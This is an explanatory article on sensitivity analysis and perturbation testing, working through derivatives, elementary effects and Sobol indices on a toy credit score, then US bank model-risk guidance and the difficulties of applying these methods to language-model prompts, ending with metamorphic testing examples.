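# Sensitivity and perturbation testing of language models with open-ended text input

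## What is sensitivity analysis, and what does it assume about a model's inputs?

Sensitivity analysis studies how variation in a model's inputs accounts for variation in its output. Engineers, climate scientists, economists and bank risk managers use it on models that turn a list of numbers into another number, to learn which inputs matter, which they can ignore, and whether a small error in one could change the result substantially. Perturbation testing applies the same idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A tester makes a deliberate change, called a perturbation, to the text a model receives and checks whether the output changes as it should. Often the output should stay the same. For example, a typing error in a question about a drug dose should not change the answer. Testers took much of their vocabulary from the numerical methods, but most of the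 assumptions behind those methods fail when the input is free text.

A bank might score loan applicants on income, existing debt, missed payments and length of credit history. Its model is a function $Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_d)$ that takes $d$ numbers and returns one, the score. An analyst can study the model by choosing the inputs, running it and recording the score, without knowing what happens inside $f$.

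Two inputs are enough to show every method at work. Let $A$ be an applicant's income and $B$ the length of the credit history, each on a scale where the mean over all applicants is 0 and the variance is 1. Let the score, in points above or below some reference value, be

$$Y = 2A + B + AB.$$

The product $AB$ is an interaction: extra income raises the score by more when the credit history is long.

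### Derivatives and one-at-a-time changes

The partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one input moves and the others stay where they are. An analyst without access to the model's code can approximate it at a point $x$ by taking a small step $h$ in input $i$ alone:

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_i} \approx \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + h, \dots, x_d) - f(x)}{h}.$$

This takes $d+1$ runs, one at the starting point and one for each input. If the code is available, automatic differentiation computes all the derivatives together with at most four to six times the computation of a single run, however many inputs there are.

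In the example, the derivatives are $2 + B$ for income and $1 + A$ for credit history. For an applicant at the mean on both, they are 2 and 1. For an applicant whose history is two standard deviations shorter than the mean ($B = -2$), the derivative for income is zero, and for anyone with a still shorter history, more income would lower the score. A derivative is a local measure that describes how the score responds to small changes around one applicant, so computing it at the mean doesn't show how the score responds for applicants elsewhere.

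One-at-a-time testing works the same way, with steps of practical size. The analyst picks a baseline, moves one input, records the change, and puts the input back before moving the next. This again takes $d+1$ runs if each input moves once. The method is popular because when the score jumps or the program crashes, she knows which input caused it. But starting from $A = B = 0$, a one-unit rise in income adds 2 points and a one-unit rise in credit history adds 1, so she would expect both together to add 3. They actually add 4, and she can find the extra point only by moving both inputs at once.

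The gap grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each input runs from −1 to 1 and the baseline sits in the middle, the region spanned by all possible one-at-a-time points fills only $1/d!$ of the input space for $d$ inputs. That is a sixth for three inputs, less than 1% for five, and about one part in 3.6 million for ten. Even these fractions overstate the coverage, because the analyst has tested only points on the axes.

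### Elementary effects

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap repair, which is to repeat the one-at-a-time procedure from many different starting points. The elementary effect of input $i$ at a point $x$ is

$$EE_i(x) = \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_d) - f(x)}{\Delta},$$

which looks like the derivative above, except that $\Delta$ is a sizeable fraction of the input's range. The analyst divides each range into a few levels, picks a random point on the resulting grid, and then moves the inputs one after another without putting them back. Such a trajectory has $d+1$ points and yields one elementary effect per input. With $r$ trajectories the whole exercise costs $r(d+1)$ runs, and $r$ is usually somewhere between 4 and 10.

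Each input then has $r$ elementary effects, and the analyst looks at their mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Many analysts now also average the absolute values, because positive and negative effects can cancel in the ordinary mean and make an influential input seem to have little effect.

In the credit score example, the simplest population that fits the description has income and history each equal to +1 or −1, with equal odds and independently of each other. There are then only four kinds of applicant.

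| Income $A$ | Credit history $B$ | Score $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 |

Moving income from −1 to +1 adds 6 points for someone with a long credit history and 2 for someone with a short one. Dividing by the step of 2 gives elementary effects of 3 and 1, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. For credit history, the effects are 2 and 0, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A standard deviation above zero means that an input's effect depends on the starting point. This can happen because the input interacts with another or because its own effect is nonlinear, and the standard deviation does not distinguish the two. The method is used for screening. It ranks inputs and identifies those that hardly matter, but it does not give the share of the output's variation that each one causes.

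### Sobol indices

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' supplied those shares in a paper of 1990. If the inputs are independent and the output has a finite variance, one can write the model as a constant, plus a function of each single input, plus a function of each pair, and so on up to all $d$ inputs together:

$$f = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots$$

Each term after the constant averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. This makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $Y$.

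The first-order index of an input is the share of variance that belongs to its own term:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

In words: hold $X_i$ at some value, average the output over everything else, and ask how much that average moves as $X_i$ varies. The total index also counts every interaction in which the input takes part. With $X_{\sim i}$ standing for all the inputs except $X_i$,

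$$S_{Ti} = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

which is the share of variance that remains, on average, when everything except $X_i$ is known.

For the credit score, the terms containing $B$ average to zero when $A$ is fixed, so $E[Y \mid A] = 2A$, which has variance 4. Likewise, $E[Y \mid B] = B$, which has variance 1. The remaining term, $AB$, has variance $E[A^2]\,E[B^2] = 1$. The covariances between these three terms are zero; for example, the covariance of $2A$ and $AB$ is $2E[A^2]\,E[B] = 0$. The output variance is therefore $4 + 1 + 1 = 6$. The four scores in the table give the same variance, since their mean is zero and their squares (16, 0, 4 and 4) average to 6.

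So the first-order indices are 4/6 for income and 1/6 for credit history, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 1/6. The total indices are 5/6 for income and 2/6 for credit history. They add up to 7/6 because both totals include the interaction.

The total index is the right one for deciding whether to drop an input from the model. In this example, half of credit history's influence comes through its interaction with income, and the first-order index leaves that half out. In the extreme case $Y = AB$, both first-order indices are zero, which would suggest that neither input matters, but both total indices are 1.

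Few real models allow the calculation by hand, so analysts estimate the indices by random sampling. They draw two independent tables of inputs, $P$ and $Q$, each with $N$ rows (one per run) and $d$ columns (one per input). For each input $i$ they then build a hybrid table $P^{(i)}$, which is $P$ with its $i$-th column taken from $Q$. Running the model on every row of all the tables costs $N(d+2)$ runs, and two common estimators are

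$$S_i \approx \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(Q_j)\big[f(P^{(i)}_j) - f(P_j)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} \approx \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big[f(P_j) - f(P^{(i)}_j)\big]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The estimator for the total index compares pairs of runs that differ only in input $i$. If income changes from $A$ to a fresh draw $A'$, the score changes by $(A - A')(2 + B)$. The mean square of this change is $2 \times 5 = 10$. Half of that is 5, and dividing by the score's variance, 6, gives 5/6 again.

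The methods differ enormously in price. The last column of the table is for a model with ten inputs.

| Method | What the analyst gets | Runs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives by small steps | Slopes at one point | $d+1$ | 11 |
| One-at-a-time changes | Effects of chosen steps from one baseline | $d+1$ | 11 |
| Elementary effects, $r = 10$ | A ranking, with a warning of interactions or curvature | $r(d+1)$ | 110 |
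| Sobol indices, $N = 1{,}000$ | First-order and total shares of variance | $N(d+2)$ | 12,000 |

12,000 runs take a little over three hours at one second each, but more than sixteen months at one hour each. People with slow models therefore screen the inputs with Morris's method first, or fit a fast statistical approximation of the model and analyse that. The first-order and total indices are a compromise, because a complete set of Sobol indices would include one for every combination of inputs, which is $2^d - 1$ indices for $d$ inputs, or 1,023 for ten.

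### What the methods take for granted

All four methods need a fixed list of inputs that the analyst can count and name, and each input must mean the same thing in every run of the model.

They also require specifying which values the inputs take. A derivative needs a single point, elementary effects need a range, and Sobol indices need a full probability distribution for each input. The choice of distribution can change the indices considerably. Suppose the bank moves into a market where credit histories vary more, so that the variance of $B$ is 4 instead of 1. The three pieces of the output variance become 4, 4 and 4. Income and credit history now have first-order indices of 1/3 each, whereas income's index was four times as large before, even though the scoring formula is the same. A Sobol index describes a model together with a population of inputs, so it is meaningless unless both are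 specified.

Derivatives, one-at-a-time changes and elementary effects also require that the size of a change in an input be meaningful. For example, everyone agrees that a one per cent increase in income is smaller than a fifty per cent increase. Sobol indices don't require this, because the analyst redraws an input from its distribution instead of changing it by a chosen amount. The output must also be a number, because every formula above subtracts or averages outputs. If a model has several numerical outputs, the analyst can treat each in turn, though the results are harder to interpret when the outputs are correlated.

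Finally, the basic Sobol method assumes that the inputs are independent. This is doubtful even for the toy example, since both income and length of credit history tend to rise with age. If $A$ and $B$ follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the output variance is 8.25, and the first-order formula gives 0.82 for income and 0.55 for credit history. These add up to 1.36, so they can't be shares of the variance. The total index for income is 0.45, below its own first-order index, which cannot happen with independent inputs. Analysts have methods for correlated inputs, but the variance no longer divides cleanly among the inputs and their interactions.

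### The standing of sensitivity analysis in US bank supervision

Banks rely on models of this type, and in April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued joint guidance on them. The guidance is widely known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defined a model as a method that processes input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be wholly qualitative, provided that the output was a quantity. Under that definition, a language model that read a loan file and returned a probability of default might well have counted as a model, but one that drafted a letter to the customer would not.

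The guidance attached to the cover letter discusses sensitivity analysis, though the letter itself does not. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted that guidance in 2017 with technical changes, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains the passage. It recommends that banks use sensitivity analysis in both development and validation, where it suits the particular model, to check that small changes in inputs and parameters move the output only within an expected range. An unexpectedly large change in output can indicate an unstable model. The supervisors also recommended varying several inputs at once, which can reveal unexpected interactions, and running separate stress tests with extreme values. Under the guidance, management should have a plan for acting on bad results, such as changing the model, relying on it less or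 limiting its use, and banks should repeat the checks periodically while a model is in use.

The passage firmly supports the idea but contains no formula or threshold, so each bank decides what range to expect.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued in letter SR 26-2 as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It no longer uses the term "sensitivity analysis". It describes testing more generally, which may include trials on data from outside the development sample, comparisons of alternative assumptions and a critical look at the inputs. The agencies say that the guidance is not enforceable and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions) as "novel and rapidly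 evolving", but other AI models remain in scope. SR 26-2 therefore covers a neural network that computes credit scores but not a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their scores. The bank must use its own risk management to decide what controls are appropriate for the chatbot.

In a bulletin issued the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as a plan, and it does not appear to have come out by mid-November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC did publish a request for comment that touches on AI, but that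 request concerns how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

On 4 November 2026, in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The bulletin's title is now the federal government's term for AI. The OCC (2026) explains in the framework that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new document is more applicable to models that are. In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the law firm Steptoe highlights the point most relevant to testing, which is that validating a system once may be insufficient if its outputs vary from run to run, or if its behaviour changes with prompts and model updates. Steptoe also stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

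### The basic vocabulary of language models

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, parts of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Its fixed vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding procedure picks one and adds it to the sequence, and this repeats until the output is complete.

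The prompt is the whole text given to the model, including instructions, examples and the question. A user of a commercial chatbot usually writes only part of it, because the company running the service puts its own instructions first. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, counting both the prompt and the output so far.

Decoding is often random. The procedure draws each next token according to the computed probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Decoding randomness is the resulting variation between outputs when someone runs the same prompt again. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the procedure always takes the most likely token, removes most of this variation. Some can remain because tiny numerical differences between runs may change which of two almost equally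 likely tokens the procedure takes, and everything after that token may then differ. Analysts of numerical models face the same problem in simulations with a random component, where they have to separate the variation caused by the inputs from the variation that would have occurred anyway. A tester who runs each version of a prompt only once cannot separate the two.

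## Why do these methods break down when the input is open-ended text?

A language model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, can then be any of $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ strings. Most of these are gibberish, but even one sensible prompt has many close neighbours. Replacing a single token gives $20 \times 99{,}999$ new strings, or about 2 million. Replacing two tokens gives $190 \times 99{,}999^2$, or about 1.9 trillion, because there are 190 pairs of positions. Adding or removing tokens gives still more. At 1,000 prompts per second, testing every single replacement would take a little over half an hour, and testing every double replacement would take about sixty years.

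### Size alone is manageable

There are too many possible prompts to test them all, but the same is true of the inputs to many numerical models that sensitivity analysts study. Ten numerical inputs, each recorded to six digits, allow $10^{60}$ combinations, and analysts test such models with a few thousand runs. Random sampling makes this possible because its error doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Suppose a share $p$ of the prompts in some population leads to wrong answers. A tester who draws $N$ prompts independently from that population can estimate $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With 1,000 draws, this is at most 1.6 percentage points, whether the population contains ten thousand prompts or $10^{100}$.

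Having many inputs is a separate problem, because the usual Sobol estimators need more runs for every input added. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that have more than 10,000 inputs. Its method takes an ordinary random sample of runs, sorts them into bins by the value of one input, and compares the variance of the output within the bins with the overall variance. It then reuses the same runs for the next input, so the number of runs does not grow with the number of inputs. The method gives only first-order indices, since total indices need far more samples, and noise can make the estimates for a thousand mostly irrelevant inputs add up to much more than 1. A 20-token prompt has only 20 inputs if each position counts as one, so the harder problem for text is whether a position can be treated as an input.

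### Word positions are not factors

A Sobol index for credit history makes sense because the same column contains credit history in every run. Prompts have no such columns. Consider two versions of a question:

- What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?
- For an adult, what is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?

The eighth word is "paracetamol" in the first version of the prompt and "daily" in the second, so a tester would learn nothing useful from measuring sensitivity to the eighth word. A longer prompt also has word positions that a shorter one lacks.

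Words depend heavily on one another, so a procedure that draws them independently will generate mostly nonsense. In the hybrid tables of the Sobol estimators, for example, the first question could take its eighth word from the second and become "What is the maximum daily dose of daily for an adult?" Nobody would ask this, but the model will still reply, and the estimator will include the reply in the average.

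Dependence also distorts the indices, as it did for income and credit history. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, consider the model

$$Y = 1.5X_1 + 1.25X_2 + X_3,$$

where the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation. If the correlation is zero, the total indices are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. At a correlation of 0.9 the same formula gives 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The equation has not changed, but anyone who knows two of the inputs can now guess the third quite accurately, so little variance is left for it to explain. Many words in a sentence are predictable from their neighbours in just this way.

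A tester can avoid the problem of shifting positions by studying one prompt at a time and treating its tokens as the inputs. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) proposes such a procedure, which requires no access to the model's internals. The results describe only how the output depends on the tokens of that prompt, so each new prompt needs its own analysis.

### No agreed distance

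Adding two letters to "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin?" gives "Is it unsafe to take ibuprofen with warfarin?", which changes the correct answer from no to yes. "Can someone on warfarin use ibuprofen without risk?" shares few words with the original question but asks nearly the same thing. Counting changed characters therefore ranks the "unsafe" version as closer to the original, even though the reworded question is closer in meaning.

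Measuring distance inside the model does not settle how large an edit to the text is. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how far various edits moved the internal vectors of small language models. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved them further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and replacing one to three words with synonyms moved them least, even though a typing error usually changes far fewer characters than a synonym does. Liu and Chu's explanation is that a typing error can break a familiar word into different tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens in place. These distances are specific to one model and its vocabulary, so another model may rank the same edits differently.

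Bank supervisors advise checking that small input changes have only a limited effect. This advice does not apply directly to text, because some small edits, such as changing "safe" to "unsafe", should have a large effect.

### No agreed distribution

The credit score's Sobol indices changed when the bank entered a new market, and engineering models can depend just as heavily on the assumed population of inputs. In *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), Hart and Gremaud give a small example:

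$$Y = 2X_2e^{-2X_1} + X_3^2.$$

A unit change in $X_2$ moves the output by about 2 when $X_1$ is near 0, but by less than 0.3 when $X_1$ is near 1. How much $X_2$ matters overall therefore depends on which values of $X_1$ are common.

Hart and Gremaud also analysed a model of how a pollutant spreads. It has nine inputs, and they initially assumed that each was equally likely to take any value within 30% of its nominal value. Under that assumption, source strength had the largest total index. They then searched for the changes to the assumed distributions that would most affect this index, without altering the physical equations or the permitted ranges. One set of changes put source strength far ahead of every other input, and the opposite set dropped it to fifth place. These were deliberately chosen extremes, and three inputs that hardly mattered at first still mattered little. The analysis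 could therefore be used to identify some inputs as safe to ignore, but not to determine reliably which input was the most important.

An engineer has a nominal value to start from and could narrow the range by taking measurements. A tester of language models has to choose among very different populations of prompts, such as a company's logs, a benchmark, or questions written by another language model, and this choice can change the result. Suppose typing errors lower accuracy by 10 percentage points on dose calculations and have no effect on general questions. The average loss is then 9 points if calculations make up 90% of the test prompts, and 1 point if they make up 10%.

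Both figures are correct for their own test distribution, the rule by which the tester draws prompts. Either may be wrong for the use distribution, which is how often each prompt occurs when the system is in use. Random sampling controls the error in estimating a figure for the test distribution, but drawing more prompts does not bring that distribution closer to actual use.

### The output needs a score

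A tester also has to turn each reply into a number before she can use any of the classical formulas. She might record whether the answer is right, or the probability the model gives to one particular token, but any such score leaves out some of the information in the reply.

Decoding randomness adds a trap that Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016), in *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models*, illustrate with a simple model,

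$$Y = \mu + \sigma W,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are uncertain inputs and $W$ is fresh random noise in every run. The average of $Y$ over the noise is just $\mu$. An analyst who averages repeated runs before computing the indices gets 1 for $\mu$ and 0 for $\sigma$, however widely $\sigma$ varies. If she computes the indices separately for each value of the noise and averages afterwards, $\sigma$ gets an average index of 0.34 when it ranges from 1 to 2 and 0.88 when it ranges from 1 to 11, with $\mu$ ranging from 0 to 1 in both cases.

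Averages can hide the effect of a prompt's wording. Suppose one wording makes a model estimate a car repair at £500 every time, and another makes it answer £250 or £750 with equal odds. Both average £500, so a tester who compares only the averages will conclude that the wording makes no difference, even though every estimate from the second wording is £250 higher or lower than the first.

### Derivatives in embedding space

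A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector that usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. The remaining steps are continuous arithmetic on these vectors, so someone with access to the model's internals can again compute derivatives.

Liu and Chu use them to explain prompt sensitivity. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the internal vectors that a model computes, at some layer, for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\log \pi(y \mid h)$ be the log probability it then gives to the correct next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function by a straight line around $h_0$:

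$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of the right-hand side is at most $\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$, the length of the gradient times the distance between the vectors. If this product were close to zero, $y$ would have nearly the same probability under both prompts.

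Liu and Chu measured both quantities in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 examples from each of several datasets. In Llama3.2-3B, on a set of science questions, the gradient was smaller in the later layers, but the distance grew from almost zero to about 70, and their product increased. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier they trained for comparison pulled images of the same class together over most of its layers. Within each model family, models with a larger average product tended to score higher on PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

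The correlation is interesting, but the explanation is weaker than it looks. The Taylor approximation drops a remainder that is guaranteed to be negligible only when $h_1$ is very close to $h_0$, and here the distance is 70. For example, the function $x^2$ has a derivative of zero at $x = 0$, so the same argument would give a bound of zero on its change between 0 and 1, but the actual change is 1. Even if the upper bound were valid, a large bound would allow a large difference in the output but not cause one. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled its vectors to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart, while a distance of 70 can only come from unscaled vectors. That distance would grow if the vectors merely became longer from layer to layer. When they forced the two internal vectors to be identical at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell, as one would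 expect under almost any explanation. They acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

A true bound would require a Lipschitz constant, a number $K$ such that changing the input by any distance changes the output by at most $K$ times that distance. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, use self-attention to combine information from different positions. Self-attention gives each position a weighted average over the positions, with more weight on vectors that have a larger dot product with its own. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

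Vectors with a single component are enough to see the problem. Suppose three positions contain the numbers 0, $c$ and $-c$, and set the operation's own parameters to 1. The first position gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. Raising its input slightly shifts the weight towards $c$ and away from $-c$, and its output changes at the rate

$$\frac{1 + 2c^2}{3}.$$

The rate is 1 for $c = 1$, 67 for $c = 10$ and 6,667 for $c = 100$, so no single $K$ can cover every value of $c$.

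Real models may still be stable. Kim and colleagues point out that self-attention has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded region, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) observes that the real input space is finite and therefore bounded. But the constant may be too large to be useful. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bounds for self-attention grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the input vectors. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a bound for the whole network, so if each of thirty layers could double a change, the bound would be $2^{30}$, about a billion.

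Even with a tight constant, most vectors in the embedding space would not correspond to any text, because the vocabulary supplies only a finite set of embeddings. If the nearest other token to "dose" is at distance $r$, any shorter step from "dose" leads to a vector that no token has, so no user can type that input. A derivative describes the limit of ever shorter steps. It can suggest which token substitutions to try, but the tester has to run the model on the new text to learn what happens.

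### Choosing a few factors by hand

A tester can restore the missing structure by varying only features she has defined. For example, she might write several versions of an instruction, put the answer options in different orders, and test every combination on the same questions. The instruction version and the option order then form a fixed list of inputs, which are independent if she uses all combinations equally often. She can use accuracy as the numeric output. Derivatives are still meaningless because wordings have no natural order or spacing, but Sobol indices don't require derivatives.

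Imagine the following accuracies:

| Instruction | Original option order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 82% | 78% |
| Wording B | 74% | 58% |
| Wording C | 80% | 76% |

With only wordings A and B, the average accuracy is 80% for A and 66% for B, so the instruction contributes a variance of 49 squared percentage points. The averages for the two option orders are 78% and 68%, so the order contributes 25. The interaction adds 9, for a total of 83. The first-order indices are 49/83 = 0.59 for the instruction and 25/83 = 0.30 for the order.

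If the tester had written C instead of B, the variances would be 1 for the instruction and 4 for the order, with no interaction, so the indices would be 0.2 and 0.8. The ranking would reverse because of one sentence she happened to write. The total variance would also fall from 83 to 5. She should report it as well, because the indices are shares of the total and don't show its size.

Published designs tend to use regression or analysis of variance, which are closely related to this calculation. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) includes or omits whole components of a prompt. In its arithmetic illustration, the question "3+2=" appears with one of two task descriptions or neither, and with any subset of five worked examples. This gives $3 \times 2^5 = 96$ prompts, and a regression on their scores estimates each component's effect.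 *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varies the formatting of questions about images. The style of the option labels, the mark after each label and the separator between options all had statistically significant effects on accuracy, even after the analysis controlled for differences between models and datasets.

The factors can also be more abstract. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, divide the variability of responses into parts due to the user's purpose, the user's phrasing and the model's instability. Separating out the instability requires running the same prompt several times, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies that don't do this may overestimate the effect of the prompt.

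Interactions between factors are harder to handle. Ten factors with two versions each make 1,024 combinations, so testers may try to save runs by estimating only the separate effect of each factor. This assumes that the effects simply add together. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) provides indirect evidence that this assumption is risky. It splits a model's behaviour into interactions of different orders, where a higher order involves more parts of the input at once, and finds that high-order interactions are the most sensitive to changes in the prompt and low-order ones the least. The evidence is indirect because these interactions are between parts of a prompt rather than between a tester's factors.

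Unlike open-ended text, the inside of a model offers a ready-made list of factors. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compute Sobol-style indices for 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, by replacing a component's output with the one it produced for another prompt. Because the components depend on one another, their theory includes an error term for dependence. The indices show which parts of the network matter for a given task and set of prompts, but they don't show a tester which rewordings are dangerous.

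A factor design supports conclusions only about the versions it contains, not about other phrasings of the instruction or features nobody thought to vary. The tester could extend the result to other wordings if she had drawn hers at random from a defined population, but a handful she wrote herself is not a random sample.

### Sampling replacements from a language model

Another repair lets a language model propose the changes. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, began with a measure for functions of binary strings, which counts the digits that one can flip individually to change the result. For a function that reports whether the number of ones is even, every digit counts. To adapt this to text, they take a sentence $x$, choose a set $P$ of word positions, and define the subset sensitivity as

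$$s(f, x, P) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X) \mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P\big).$$

Here $f$ is a classifier's score between −1 and 1, and $X$ is a random sentence from a distribution over natural text. In practice, Hahn and colleagues use a language model to fill in the positions in $P$ based on the rest of the sentence. They do this ten times and compute the variance of the resulting scores.

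One example is the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The language model replaces one adjective with words that suit the others, such as "brilliant" or "charming", so the rating stays positive every time and the sensitivity is 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" range from "honest" to "bleak", and the sensitivity is 0.58.

A zero for one adjective can be misleading, because replacing the whole phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive" could make the review negative. Block sensitivity allows for this. It divides the sentence into non-overlapping blocks $P_1, \dots, P_k$, adds up their subset sensitivities, and takes the division with the largest sum:

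$$bs(f, x) = \max_{P_1, \dots, P_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} s(f, x, P_i).$$

This method avoids several of the violated assumptions. It needs no permanent list of factors, since the blocks can differ from sentence to sentence, and no distance measure, since the replacements are random draws. Each draw depends on the surrounding words, so the method also preserves the dependence between words. For sentences of a fixed length, averaging the subset sensitivity over the distribution and dividing by the variance of the output gives the total Sobol index of that block of positions. The predictable adjective gets a zero for the same reason that the indices are tiny in Hart and Gremaud's example with correlated inputs.

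Finding the exact maximum takes many model runs. A 20-word sentence has $2^{20} - 1$ non-empty sets of positions, so trying ten replacements for each set would take over ten million runs. A tester therefore has to restrict the sets she considers.

Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 language tasks to explain why some are harder than others for simple classifiers, and they found higher values for the harder tasks. Focusing on typical text was reasonable for that purpose, but it limits the measure when it is used to test a chatbot. Typing errors and the strange strings an attacker might use are improbable under the language model that generates the replacements, so they rarely or never appear. In the published estimates, each replacement also has as many tokens as the original, which excludes insertions and deletions. The measure uses a classification score as the output,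 so testing free-text replies would require a different score.

High sensitivity can be correct. A review that describes "a painfully bleak ode to bad behavior" should get a lower rating than one that describes a funny ode, so a classifier with zero sensitivity at the word "bleak" would be wrong. A tester needs to know the correct output for the changed text before she can count a changed output as an error.

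## Which changes to a prompt should leave the answer unchanged?

There is no agreed definition of a small change to text, so testers start from a rule about meaning. They decide in advance how the correct answers to the original and changed prompts should be related, then check whether the model's two outputs are related in the same way. Usually, the rule is that the answer should stay the same. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if it changes neither the correct answer nor the information needed to reach it.

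Software engineers have used such rules since 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. The method helps with programs whose correct output is unknown or expensive to establish, which the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the oracle problem. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the rule as an implication. For two inputs it is

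$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big).$$

If two inputs are related by $R_i$, their outputs must be related by $R_o$. For example, $x^2 = (-x)^2$, so an engineer can test a squaring program by running it on 1,234.5 and −1,234.5 and comparing the results, without knowing the correct square. For a language model, $R_i$ might be "the second question is a paraphrase of the first" and $R_o$ might be "the two answers agree". The tester needs no answer key, so she can use any text she has. However, a model also passes if it gives the same wrong answer twice.

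### One question, six kinds of change

A multiple-choice question might read, "A child weighs 20 kg. The dose of paracetamol is 12.5 mg per kg. How many milligrams is one dose?" The options are 25, 125, 250 and 2,500, and the correct answer is 250. Some versions of each common type of perturbation preserve this answer, and others don't.

| Change | The answer stays 250 mg | The answer changes or becomes unclear |
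|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "How many miligrams is one dose?" | "12.5 gm per kg" |
| Formatting | "A CHILD WEIGHS 20 KG." | "125 mg per kg", after a script strips out full stops |
| Word substitution | "acetaminophen" for "paracetamol" | "one day" for "one dose" |
| Paraphrase | "At 12.5 mg per kg, what single dose of paracetamol, in milligrams, does a 20 kg child need?" | "How much paracetamol should a 20 kg child have?" |
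| Added text | "The child's brother weighs 30 kg." | "The child has since gained 4 kg." |
| Reordered options | 2,500, 250, 25, 125 | Any order that puts "none of the above" first |

A common way to simulate typing errors is to swap two adjacent characters. This is usually harmless in ordinary words, but it can turn "mg" into "gm", an old abbreviation for grams, or "12.5" into "21.5". Testers can exclude numbers and units from the swaps, but they also have to limit how much they alter each word. Cho and colleagues generated a misspelling that changed "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, and a reader who sees only the misspelled version may not be able to work out the original.

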